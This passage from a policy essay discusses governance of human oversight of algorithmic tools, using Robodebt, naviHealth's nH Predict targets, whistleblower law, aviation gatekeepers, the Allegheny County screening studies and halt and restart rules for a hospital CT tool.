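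The warning was left out again when the proposal went to Cabinet. The version that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging, stated that no legislation was necessary, and claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Withnell had misled DSS officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging.

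More warnings followed once the scheme was running.

| When | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilots didn't respond, so averaging would decide far more cases than planned | Staff drafted a briefing for the head of DHS, but Withnell said that it would not go to her |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, said that the process couldn't find the information needed to check a discrepancy | She told her supervisor, a help desk, her assistant director and her director, then e-mailed the head of DHS, who did not engage with her concerns |
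| January 2017 | The acting head of DHS noticed the criticism and asked for legal advice on averaging | Staff stopped work on the request, on the orders of the permanent head, according to the Royal Commission |
| February and March 2017 | The Ombudsman asked DSS for its legal advice | DSS withheld the 2014 advice at first, then sent it with a false explanation |
| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was unlawful | DHS did not appeal, but carried on averaging in other cases |
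| June 2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | DHS never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | A law firm told DSS in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |

Two court cases finally ended the practice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and in November the government announced that it would stop relying solely on averaging. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

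### What the investigators concluded

All the mechanisms above appear in the findings of the Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. It described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and departments under such pressure to save money that concerns went "either unexpressed or unheard". One official described a fear of giving bad news to Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS. The Royal Commission thought this fear might explain why she never received the briefing on the pilots, but that she might also have preferred to hear the results orally.

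The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it and found that two of them, Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct, though it agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

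According to the Royal Commission, Morrison should have asked why the Cabinet proposal contradicted the briefing he had signed. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his officials, partly because this was one of 51 proposals in a single budget submission. The second explanation is less sinister but no more reassuring for anyone designing a reporting system, because a minister with 51 proposals to read will miss what his staff leave out.

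Robodebt also shows how a second channel can fail along with the first. The Ombudsman should have been independent, but he depended on the two departments for evidence and gave substantial weight to a letter from the head of DSS, who didn't know about the 2014 advice. The departments then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Taylor's e-mail did reach the top, but it still failed. The model above counts a warning as a success once it arrives, so it overstates how often warnings succeed.

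The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends several remedies that would suit other organisations. It recommends better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and for managers to review and respond to it. It also recommends that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they won't. The hospital could apply the same rule, with a shorter deadline, to any draft finding about the CT tool.

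### Protected routes in the EU and California

Some laws protect people who report concerns without going through their managers, and a few require employers to provide a channel for doing so. The account below of the EU's whistleblower directive and California's SB 53 is unconfirmed, so anyone planning to rely on either law should check its current text.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers companies that train the largest AI models, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires only "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to provide an internal reporting channel.

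| | EU directive, through the AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide an internal channel | Generally, employers with at least 50 workers | Large frontier developers |
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own rules |
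| Anonymous reports | Each country decides whether employers must accept them | Large developers must accept them |
| Updates to the reporter | Receipt within seven days and feedback, usually within three months | Every month, on the investigation and any action |
| Updates to directors | None required | At least every quarter, to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses |

SB 53 doesn't protect the radiologist, because her hospital only uses an AI tool. Even at a large developer, the law covers fairly few employees. An engineer who notices a danger may have no protection under it if safety incidents aren't part of her job, though other California law may help her. The law also sets a very high bar for "catastrophic", at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

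The EU directive covers far more people, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, and a tool can work badly without breaking the law. If the radiologist reports that the tool flags nearly everyone who has had surgery, she may not be describing a breach. Reporting that the hospital kept using the tool after learning that it might be dangerous would describe a breach of Article 26(5), but that provision probably won't apply to the CT tool until August 2028. Until then she would have to rely on other rules, such as data-protection law or her own country's protections for health workers.

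SB 53's updates are worth copying even where the law doesn't apply. Reporters who get a monthly message know that someone is looking into the problem, which should reduce their sense of futility. The quarterly report makes it harder for one executive to keep a warning from the board, and not sending it to anyone accused in the warning stops that person from managing the response. The hospital's risk office could send both using a case number and a shared mailbox.

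Anonymity is harder to provide in a small team. If only two radiologists work nights, anyone who has seen the rota can tell who wrote a detailed report about the night of 14 October. The risk office should remove dates and scanner numbers before it discusses the report with the clinical lead, and warn the reporter when that isn't enough to hide their identity.

### Noise and weakened responsibility

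Managers have reasonable objections to these routes. People may use them for grudges, misunderstandings and complaints about the rota, and someone has to read it all. Suppose that the hospital's channel receives 40 reports a year and each takes three hours to check. If four of them are serious, the hospital spends 30 hours for every serious warning, which is cheap if it prevents even one missed bleed. With 1,000 reports and the same four serious ones, the cost would be 750 hours each, and whoever read them would probably start to skim. (These figures are invented, and it is unconfirmed how much noise such channels produce in practice.)

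A narrow scope like SB 53's limits the number of reports, but staff then have to decide whether a concern qualifies, and those who are unsure may say nothing. A hospital would do better to accept all concerns about the tool's safety and have the risk office sort them quickly. The office can send complaints about the rota back to the clinical lead, though several at once may point to the staffing problem behind the unchecked scans.

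The objection about responsibility is more serious. A clinical lead can't fix a fault that staff report only to the risk office, and she can later say, truthfully, that nobody told her. Robodebt gives this objection some support. The Ombudsman relied on the head of DSS, ministers relied on the Ombudsman, and everyone could point to someone else's assurance. Adding another reviewer might have made people more confident without making any of them check the law.

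By default, the risk office should pass each warning to the manager, in this case the clinical lead, without the reporter's name, and give her a deadline to respond in writing. It should go to her superiors only if the warning is about her own conduct, she misses the deadline, or her answer doesn't deal with the problem. Anyone who then takes over the decision should sign for it.

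## Should managers see individual overseers' decisions?

The risk office removes the reporter's name before passing a warning to the clinical lead. The radiologists' ordinary decisions are not anonymous, because the CT tool's log links every override to the person who made it. The clinical lead could use the log to see who rejected what. She would learn useful things about her staff, but they might override the tool less often if they knew she was looking.

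### What individual figures can reveal

Team figures can hide large differences between people. Suppose team A has five radiologists, each of whom sees 20 of the month's 100 wrong outputs (all the hospital figures in this section are invented). Four of them together catch 57 of their 80, or 71%, and the fifth catches only three of her 20. A manager who sees only the team's hit rate of 60% can't tell that the fifth radiologist's patients are at much greater risk than the others'.

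The clinical lead would need to find out why. The fifth radiologist may be approving outputs carelessly, which might show up in the log as reviews lasting a few seconds. She may not know how often the tool goes wrong after head surgery, and an afternoon's training could help. Or she may work most of the night shifts, with too many scans and no colleague to ask. Individual data can also reveal uneven standards. If one radiologist rejects the tool's finding whenever a scan is slightly blurred and another always accepts it, a patient's treatment depends on who is on duty.

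But it is harder to compare people than teams, because the numbers are smaller. If the hospital splits its monthly sample of 300 accepted outputs evenly, each radiologist gets 60. Suppose all five accept wrong outputs at exactly the same rate, 2%. Any one of them then has about a 12% chance of three or more errors in her sample. The chance that this happens to at least one of the five is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵ = 0.47

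So in almost half of all months, bad luck alone would make an overseer look at least twice as careless as she is. The lead would need several months of data before drawing any conclusion about one person.

### When a measure becomes a target

People change their behaviour when a number affects their pay or reputation, and the number may stop measuring what it used to. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

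Managers can distort override rates even without setting a formal target. Suppose the clinical lead asks a radiologist why she overrides 8% of outputs when her colleagues override 5%. She may have been right every time, since the override rate alone doesn't show who is right. But explaining herself is tiresome, so the next month she lets a few doubtful outputs stand and corrects some reports without recording an override. Her rate falls to 5%, which makes the team look more consistent to the lead and the tool look better to the safety officer.

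This would also delay escalation, which the rule requires at eight overrides a day. Team A would normally reach that threshold about 2.4 days after the tool's error rate rose to 15%. If the radiologists stop recording a third of their overrides, the average wait is about nine days, and the tool produces about 60 extra wrong outputs in that time instead of 16.

### naviHealth's length-of-stay target

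The best-documented example of such a target comes from naviHealth, a company that manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with similar people in a database of six million.

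Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, run the algorithm and gather the medical records. They can approve a longer stay or refer the case to a medical director, but only medical directors, who are doctors, can refuse payment. The coordinators are overseers because their job includes judging whether the algorithm's estimate fits the patient.

Ross and Herman (2023) report in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news site STAT, that the company's internal documents instructed coordinators to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The company calculated this across all of a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients in 2023, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. A 2023 staff presentation showed month by month how employees were doing against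 the target.

Former employees told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the goal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. She blamed the late paperwork on the number of patients she had to handle.

UnitedHealth disputed this account. A spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If someone missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, but they would not apply the target to an individual patient's care. The company also told STAT that it doesn't review employees solely on how closely they follow the algorithm.

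Even on the company's account, the target was a bad idea. The gap between predicted and actual stays is some of the best evidence of whether the algorithm works. Once staff have to keep that gap below 1%, a small gap could mean that the predictions are good or that staff are making patients' stays fit them. If naviHealth later added those stays to its database, the algorithm would partly learn from its own predictions. (It is unconfirmed whether the company does this.)

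A total across patients allows some flexibility, but 1% leaves very little. If one of the ten patients catches pneumonia and needs six more days, the other nine have to leave a combined five days early. The 2023 document also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If these counted towards the total in the obvious way, a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days who returned to hospital after five would have given her coordinator 12 days to spare.

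Lynch said the company also counted appeals against each coordinator, and that a supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high." Appeals are one of the few independent checks on a refusal to pay, and counting them this way gives coordinators a reason to discourage them. The company said it asked patients why they had appealed so that it could improve its services, and that it wasn't trying to intimidate anyone.

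Several former employees thought that the algorithm itself was helpful. Their complaint was about managers who treated its estimate as a deadline.

### The lawsuit over naviHealth

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a case known as *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. More plaintiffs have since joined, and they want to represent everyone in a similar position. They allege in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2024) that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

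In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The main question now is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise to patients that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

UnitedHealth's position has changed little. In a press statement published in Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023), its subsidiary Optum said that the tool is a guide for planning patients' care and does not decide coverage, and that the lawsuit has no merit. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, filed in February 2026, supports this with sworn statements. According to these, about 1,500 coordinators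 review continuing stays and use the tool to help schedule their reviews, while about 122 medical directors make every decision to refuse payment, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on the tool.

No court has yet decided whether any of the claims in this table are true.

| Claim | Basis | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|
| The company set targets of 3% in 2022 and under 1% in 2023 | Internal documents that STAT obtained | Told STAT that the 1% target was one of several measures. In court, denies using targets to limit employees' discretion |
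| Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal | Former employees' accounts, and an allegation in the complaint | Denies it |
| The algorithm replaced doctors' judgement | Allegation in the complaint | Denies it, with sworn statements |
| The algorithm has a 90% error rate | Allegation that relies on successful appeals | Denies it |
| Refusals of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled | Senate staff finding, as the court summarised it | Denies that the algorithm significantly increased refusals |

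UnitedHealth Group denied allegations about targets and discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 10,000 patients were refused care, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those 20 would probably have stronger cases than most, so their success wouldn't show that the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The 0.2% figure also comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans Americans buy on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces.

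The sworn statements don't settle the matter either. Even if a doctor signs every refusal, the target could still affect the outcome, because coordinators choose which cases to approve and which to send to the doctor. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, explains in a sworn statement how staff use the tool but doesn't mention length-of-stay targets there.

The closest thing to an official finding is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to the court's summary of the report, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The report itself gives unconfirmed rates of 10.9% in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These seem to cover requests made before patients entered a facility, whereas the 1% target applied to patients who were already there.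 The figures also don't prove that the algorithm caused the rise, since the company changed both the reviewers and the tool they used.

UnitedHealth's files may provide more evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records for its post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the nH Predict algorithm. The court did not order it to release the algorithm's source code.

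Those personnel records may still not show whether the company punished people for disagreeing with the algorithm. A human resources director stated under oath that the files generally give no reason for a dismissal beyond a code such as "voluntary" or "involuntary". An employer that wants to be able to prove it never punished an overseer for an override should write down its reasons at the time.

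The case is still a long way from trial. In May, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). On 1 September, the judge extended one of the plaintiffs' deadlines to 14 October and told the parties to propose changes to the others (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). It is unconfirmed whether the later dates have moved.

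### The aviation gatekeeper

Airlines can learn from individual pilots' flights without showing managers who flew them. (The details of aviation practice below are unconfirmed.) Airliners record a large number of measurements on every flight, and many airlines routinely analyse them for signs of danger, such as a landing approach that is too fast. European rules require a non-punitive programme of this kind for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes. In the US these programmes are voluntary.

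A typical programme works like this:

1. Software flags a flight on which, for example, the aircraft came in too fast.
2. An analyst checks that the event was real and not a sensor fault.
3. If the data don't explain what happened, a gatekeeper identifies the crew and contacts them. The gatekeeper is usually a pilot whom the pilots' union has chosen or approved, and hardly anyone else can link a flight to its crew.
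4. The gatekeeper passes on the crew's explanation without their names.
5. The safety team looks for patterns and recommends changes to training or procedures. Managers see the patterns but not the names.

If 40 crews approach the same airport too fast, the airline can investigate the approach procedure without identifying them. If one pilot keeps making the same mistake, the gatekeeper can arrange extra training confidentially.

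The airline and the pilots agree in advance on when this protection ends. European guidance lists gross negligence and a significant continuing safety concern as grounds for revealing a pilot's name. The US regulator promises not to use data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Evidence for the practice is encouraging but limited. Airlines report finding and fixing hazards that nobody had reported, and flying became much safer as the programmes spread. But aircraft, cockpit warnings and training improved over the same period, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of programmes with and without a gatekeeper. The evidence that pilots care about the protection is stronger. American Airlines' separate scheme for reporting safety problems lapsed in 2008 because the airline and the pilots' union couldn't agree on protection from discipline.

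A hospital could appoint a senior radiologist as gatekeeper, chosen by her colleagues and with no say over their pay or appraisals. In the example above, she would talk to the fifth radiologist and learn that most of the missed errors happened on short-staffed nights. She could then tell the clinical lead that short staffing at night was causing missed errors, without saying whose they were. Someone else would have to check the gatekeeper's own scans. She might be too lenient with her friends, so the risk office should review a few of her closed cases each year.

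The airline analogy fails when a patient is in danger. An airline can study a fast approach after the plane has landed safely, but a bleed missed on a scan needs immediate attention. Whoever finds one must correct the report and tell the patient's doctors, even if that reveals who read the scan. The gatekeeper's confidentiality should cover only the later search for patterns.

### Data protection and works councils

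In Europe, the law limits how far a hospital can monitor its radiologists. (The legal details here are unconfirmed.) A log entry that identifies a radiologist is her personal data under the GDPR. The hospital needs a specific purpose for using the data, may use only what that purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them for that purpose. A hospital that collects override data to make patients safer can't simply reuse them to set bonuses. Asking radiologists for consent rarely helps, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Systematic monitoring may also require a data protection impact assessment before it starts.

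*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned an employer that read an engineer's private messages. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the employer had warned him, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A hospital that gives the clinical lead everyone's named decisions would struggle to show that no less intrusive method would work if a gatekeeper could find the same problems.

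In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a say over any technical system that can monitor staff behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it for that. The CT tool's log would probably qualify, so a private hospital would need the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. Staff councils in public hospitals have similar rights under other laws. The US has no general federal equivalent.

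The AI Act will also require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so software that used AI to score the radiologists' overrides would need its own overseers.

The hospital still has to keep some names, because a patient's medical record must show who read the scan. Article 26 of the AI Act also sets a minimum period for keeping logs. The hospital can restrict access to these records and use a separate copy without names for monitoring.

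### Who should see what

The rules below are an untested proposal for the hospital. The periods are invented, so the hospital would have to check them against local law.

| Who | Level of detail | Purpose | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each radiologist | Her own decisions and the results of later checks, next to the team average | To learn from her mistakes | 12 months |
| Gatekeeper | Named decisions that a check or an unusual pattern has flagged | To find out why, and to arrange help | 90 days, or until she closes the case |
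| Clinical safety officer | Individual cases, with codes instead of names | To find faults in the tool and in how staff use it | 12 months |
| Clinical lead | Figures for the team and for large enough shifts | To decide on staffing, training and limits on the tool | 24 months |
| Risk office | The lead's figures, and a record of who has looked at named data | To check that people follow these rules | 24 months |
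| Chief executive and board | Trends for the whole hospital | To decide on money and policy | Five years |

The codes protect anonymity only modestly, because someone who knows the rota may recognise a colleague from the time of a scan. The safety officer should therefore not pass individual cases to the clinical lead unless the lead needs them to protect a patient or investigate a serious incident.

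Outside those emergencies and investigations, the lead should learn a name from the monitoring data only if there is strong evidence that a radiologist falsified a record or deliberately signed off scans without looking at them, if a serious risk to patients continues after the gatekeeper has tried to help, or if the law requires disclosure. An unusual override rate would never be enough. The gatekeeper and the head of the risk office should both have to agree to release the name, and they should tell the radiologist first unless she might destroy evidence. These limits apply only to the monitoring data, so anyone who thinks a colleague is unfit to work that night should phone the lead at once.

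No one should set individual targets for overriding or agreeing with the tool. The hospital can still discipline a radiologist for proven misconduct, but it should base that decision on an investigation of what she did.

Small teams need a separate rule. If only two radiologists work nights, each can use the night shift's hit rate to infer how the other is doing, and the lead can infer nearly as much. The hospital could withhold any performance figure for fewer than five people, or for a group in which one person handled more than half the cases. It should combine the night shift with a larger group instead. It must also leave out any total that would let a reader work out the missing figure by subtraction.

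Adding more months won't help, because the figure will still come from the same two people. If the whole department has only three radiologists, the hospital should admit that it can't make them anonymous. The gatekeeper, who may have to come from another hospital, could then write a short account of the problems and let the radiologists read it and add comments before sending it to the lead. Workload figures can stay in the report however small the team is, because they describe staffing and not anyone's decisions.

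## Which powers to intervene should superiors have?

Under the rules above, the clinical lead sees her team's figures but rarely anyone's name. Those rules don't cover what she may do about the figures. "Authority over the CT tool" could mean any of nine powers, and a hospital can grant some without the others.

| Power | Good use by a superior | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read reports | Spot a trend and pay for a remedy | Very little, unless she holds other powers too |
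| Read live data | Notice at 2 a.m. that the queue has stopped moving | She steps into a case on the strength of one number |
| Instruct an overseer | Tell radiologists to ignore the tool after head surgery | She tells them to override less |
| Countermand an override | Correct a radiologist who wrongly rejected a real bleed | She restores a wrong output on a scan she hasn't read |
| Halt | Stop a faulty tool when no overseer is free | Patients lose the tool's help for no good reason |
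| Restart | Bring back a useful tool after a repair | The fault is still there |
| Change alert thresholds | Cut the false alarms that tire staff | One setting affects every later scan |
| Remove an overseer's access | Lock a stolen account | She locks out a critic |
| Alter logs | Correct a wrong patient number | Nobody can establish what happened |

### Arguments for and against

The simplest reason to give superiors some of these powers is that overseers are sometimes absent. In the October specimen, the night team was one radiologist short on 11 of 31 nights. If the only radiologist on duty is busy with a patient when the tool fails, someone else has to be able to stop it.

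Superiors also have a wider view. The radiologist knows that one scan looks wrong, while the clinical lead may know that two other scanners have the same fault or that the vendor has just withdrawn an update. The lead is also accountable for the department, and if she must answer for a tool she can't switch off, she could become a scapegoat, like an overseer without real powers.

However, a superior usually knows less about the individual case. She may also have a commercial interest in the result, since a halt lengthens waiting times and a high override rate makes an expensive purchase look like a mistake. Sharing a power can also make responsibility unclear. If the lead and the radiologist can both halt the tool, each may wait for the other to do it.

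These arguments apply more strongly to some of the nine powers than to others. A superior's lack of knowledge about the case is a strong objection to countermanding a decision on one scan, but a weak one to halting a tool that has failed on three scanners. Commercial interest is a good reason to worry about restarts, thresholds and countermands, but much less so about halts. A halt normally disadvantages the superior, so a manager who wants to save money or hide a problem will rarely switch the tool off to do it.

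### Single cases and general rules

An instruction can cover one patient or all of them. When the clinical lead tells everyone to ignore the tool after head surgery, she is using her knowledge of the pattern, which is better than any one radiologist's. But to tell a radiologist to accept the tool's output for a particular scan, she needs to know about that scan.

The lead should be free to give general instructions in writing, but should reverse an override only if she has read the scan herself. The radiologist's decision and reason should stay in the record next to hers, and the lead is then responsible for the reading. A chief executive who can't read a scan should never reverse a radiologist's decision. General instructions should not forbid overrides altogether, because that would probably take away the authority that Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have.

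Changing a threshold can do more damage than countermanding a decision. Suppose the CT tool moves 260 scans a month up the queue, and a higher threshold would cut that to 130. If four of the 130 scans that lose their priority show a real bleed, four patients a month will wait longer (all these figures except the 260 are invented). The lead would have to countermand four decisions to do the same harm, and the radiologists would know about each one, whereas nobody would see a decision to object to under the new threshold. The governance committee should therefore set the tool's thresholds, as it does for escalation.

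Superiors need a quick way to remove a staff member's access when that person's password is stolen or they turn up drunk. This leaves one fewer person watching the tool, so whoever removes the access must find a replacement for that shift. The lead can reasonably suspend access until the next working day, but a longer removal should need the risk office's agreement.

No superior needs to alter a log. If an entry is wrong, someone can add a dated correction and leave the original in place.

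### Supervisors in Allegheny County

Some of the best field evidence on superiors intervening in individual decisions comes from child welfare. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener collects the details and runs the tool. It searches county records on the family and gives a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether the child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the family again.

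State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For most other reports, such as neglect, the screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the score for removal from home was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and only a supervisor could override it. Researchers often call this a "mandatory screen-in", which is misleading because supervisors did override the default.

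Staff often overrode these defaults. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff concurred with 61% of them between December 2016 and November 2018, so they overrode 39%. A 2024 research review by the same department cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter. The two figures may cover different periods or use different ways of counting cases, but this is unconfirmed.

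The 39% doesn't show whether the supervisors were right. It also doesn't show how often they overruled a screener, because it counts final decisions, and a supervisor who overrode the default may have been agreeing with the screener who brought her the case.

A technical fault let researchers see whether staff notice bad outputs. Until February 2019, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. Most errors were small, and most of the wrong scores were too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

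*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. This suggests that people with their own information can correct a faulty tool without being told it is faulty.

A later study, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), found less favorable results for the cases that needed a supervisor. Across 14,475 referrals, it compared those with the same displayed score and similar details. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, but only about four points less likely when it was too high.

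Of these referrals, 1,494 had a default to investigate, and staff investigated 63% of them. A supervisor who can cancel an investigation is most useful when the score is too high. In those cases, supervisors approved investigations about five percentage points less often for referrals handled by experienced screeners, with no clear change for other screeners. The differences between groups of screeners could easily be chance. So there is fairly good evidence that staff as a whole caught scores that were too low, but only weak evidence that supervisors caught scores that were too high.

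Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving White children. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 6.0 points among the referrals with the highest scores, where it shrank most and where the default usually applied.

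They also counted misses, which are cases where the county decided not to investigate and a court removed a child within six months. The miss rate fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children, and the improvement came from high-risk referrals. But more investigations of those referrals also ended without a removal. Whether that is a drawback depends on how much an investigation helps or harms a family when the child stays at home.

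Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. They also write that, as far as they know, its arrival didn't coincide with other changes to screening. But the county's 2019 summary lists several, including new rules for home visits and a bigger role for screeners in recommending decisions. The last change matters here because it altered how screeners and supervisors share the work around the time the tool arrived.

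A second county, in the western United States, tried a score with no default. In the working paper *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. Teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams with access to it investigated somewhat fewer low-risk referrals but did not investigate more high-risk ones, and the effect faded with time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest making investigation the default for high-risk referrals and letting teams override it if they give a reason.

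Comparing the counties isn't enough to conclude that defaults with a supervisor's approval work and bare scores don't, because the counties differ in many other ways. Haim and Vaithianathan also couldn't separate morning from afternoon meetings held before the tool arrived, because the timestamps were unreliable.

None of these studies compares overrides that need a supervisor's approval with overrides that screeners can make alone, so they can't show that requiring approval improves decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova say they studied patterns of decisions, not their quality, because they had no good record of which children were really at risk. The approval rule may also discourage justified overrides. In interviews cited in the county's 2024 review, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

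Research on courts gives another reason not to assume that the final human decision is the better one. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which only some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Kentucky judges replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

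The child-welfare studies are also about people close to the work who decide one case at a time. They contain almost nothing about chief executives, or about halting a tool, restarting it or locking someone out, so the argument about those powers has to rest on reasoning and invented numbers.

### Halting and restarting

Suppose the clinical lead and her deputy are each reachable with probability 0.95 when someone needs a decision, and each is inclined to misuse a power with probability 0.01, for example by restarting a faulty tool to meet a target. The hospital could let either of them act alone, or require both to agree.

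| Rule | Someone can act | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Either may act | 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% | 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% |
| Both must agree | 0.95² = 90.25% | 0.01² = 0.01% |
| Both must agree, but the second person is a subordinate who complies half the time | 90.25% | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% |

A two-person rule almost eliminates misuse if the two people judge independently. If the second person depends on the first for her next promotion, the risk is 50 times higher, though still half that of a superior acting alone. (The last row counts only misuse that the superior starts.)

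In the table, requiring both people adds 9.5 failures to act per 100 occasions and prevents about two misuses. The rule is therefore worth having only if a misuse does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as a failure to act. With the compliant subordinate, the threshold is about 6.4 times.

One person should be able to stop the CT tool without anyone else's agreement. If the stop turns out to be needless, radiologists read scans in the ordinary order for a few hours, which is much less harmful than the bleeds they may miss if nobody stops the tool in time.

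With restarts, by contrast, a wrong decision is worse than a late one. A late restart means a few more hours without the tool, while a wrongful one puts a faulty tool back in use on about 67 scans a day. A two-person rule does little harm here when the decision can wait until morning. If the hospital tries to reach both people on three separate occasions, and the chances are independent, the probability of reaching both on at least one occasion is 1 − 0.0975³, or 99.9%.

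This argument depends on how likely people are to misuse a power, which no hospital can measure, although the risk office can test how often they answer the phone. If the true probability of misuse were 0.1% instead of 1%, a misuse would have to be about 48 times as bad as a failure to act to justify a two-person rule, so the rule would be hard to defend for any urgent decision. The rule would still make sense for a restart that can wait.

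If both people work in radiology, the same waiting-time target affects both, and the real risk of misuse will be well above 0.01%. When the lead or her deputy decides in writing to restart the tool, someone outside the lead's chain of command should therefore sign too. The clinical safety officer is a good choice if the head of the risk office writes her appraisal.

Before making that decision, they should at least know what caused the fault and what the vendor changed, and the tool should have passed a test on stored scans with known results, including the scans it got wrong. Even 100 correct results in a row would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, so radiologists should check every output for the first few days.

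Giving more people the power to halt the tool soon stops helping. A third person would raise the chance that someone can act from 99.75% to 99.99%, but would also raise the risk of misuse from about 2% to 3%.

### When halting does harm

The case for easy halts depends on radiologists being able to manage without the tool, but some services can't manage without theirs. In one example, with invented figures, an AI system ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency. If staff switch it off, nurses have to rank everyone by hand, and two seriously ill patients wait dangerously long each hour. The system develops a fault that makes it rank one seriously ill patient too low each hour.

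Halting the system would double the harm. If nurses instead re-check every patient it ranks as non-urgent and catch half of its errors, the harm falls to one patient every two hours, which is better than either halting the system or leaving it alone.

For systems like this, the person on duty needs a middle option that she can use alone, such as restricting the system to certain patients or adding a manual check. She should still have the power to halt it completely, because a worse fault could put five patients an hour at risk. But the hospital should tell her in advance roughly how bad a fault has to be before a full halt does less harm than keeping the system running, because she can't work that out in a crowded waiting room.

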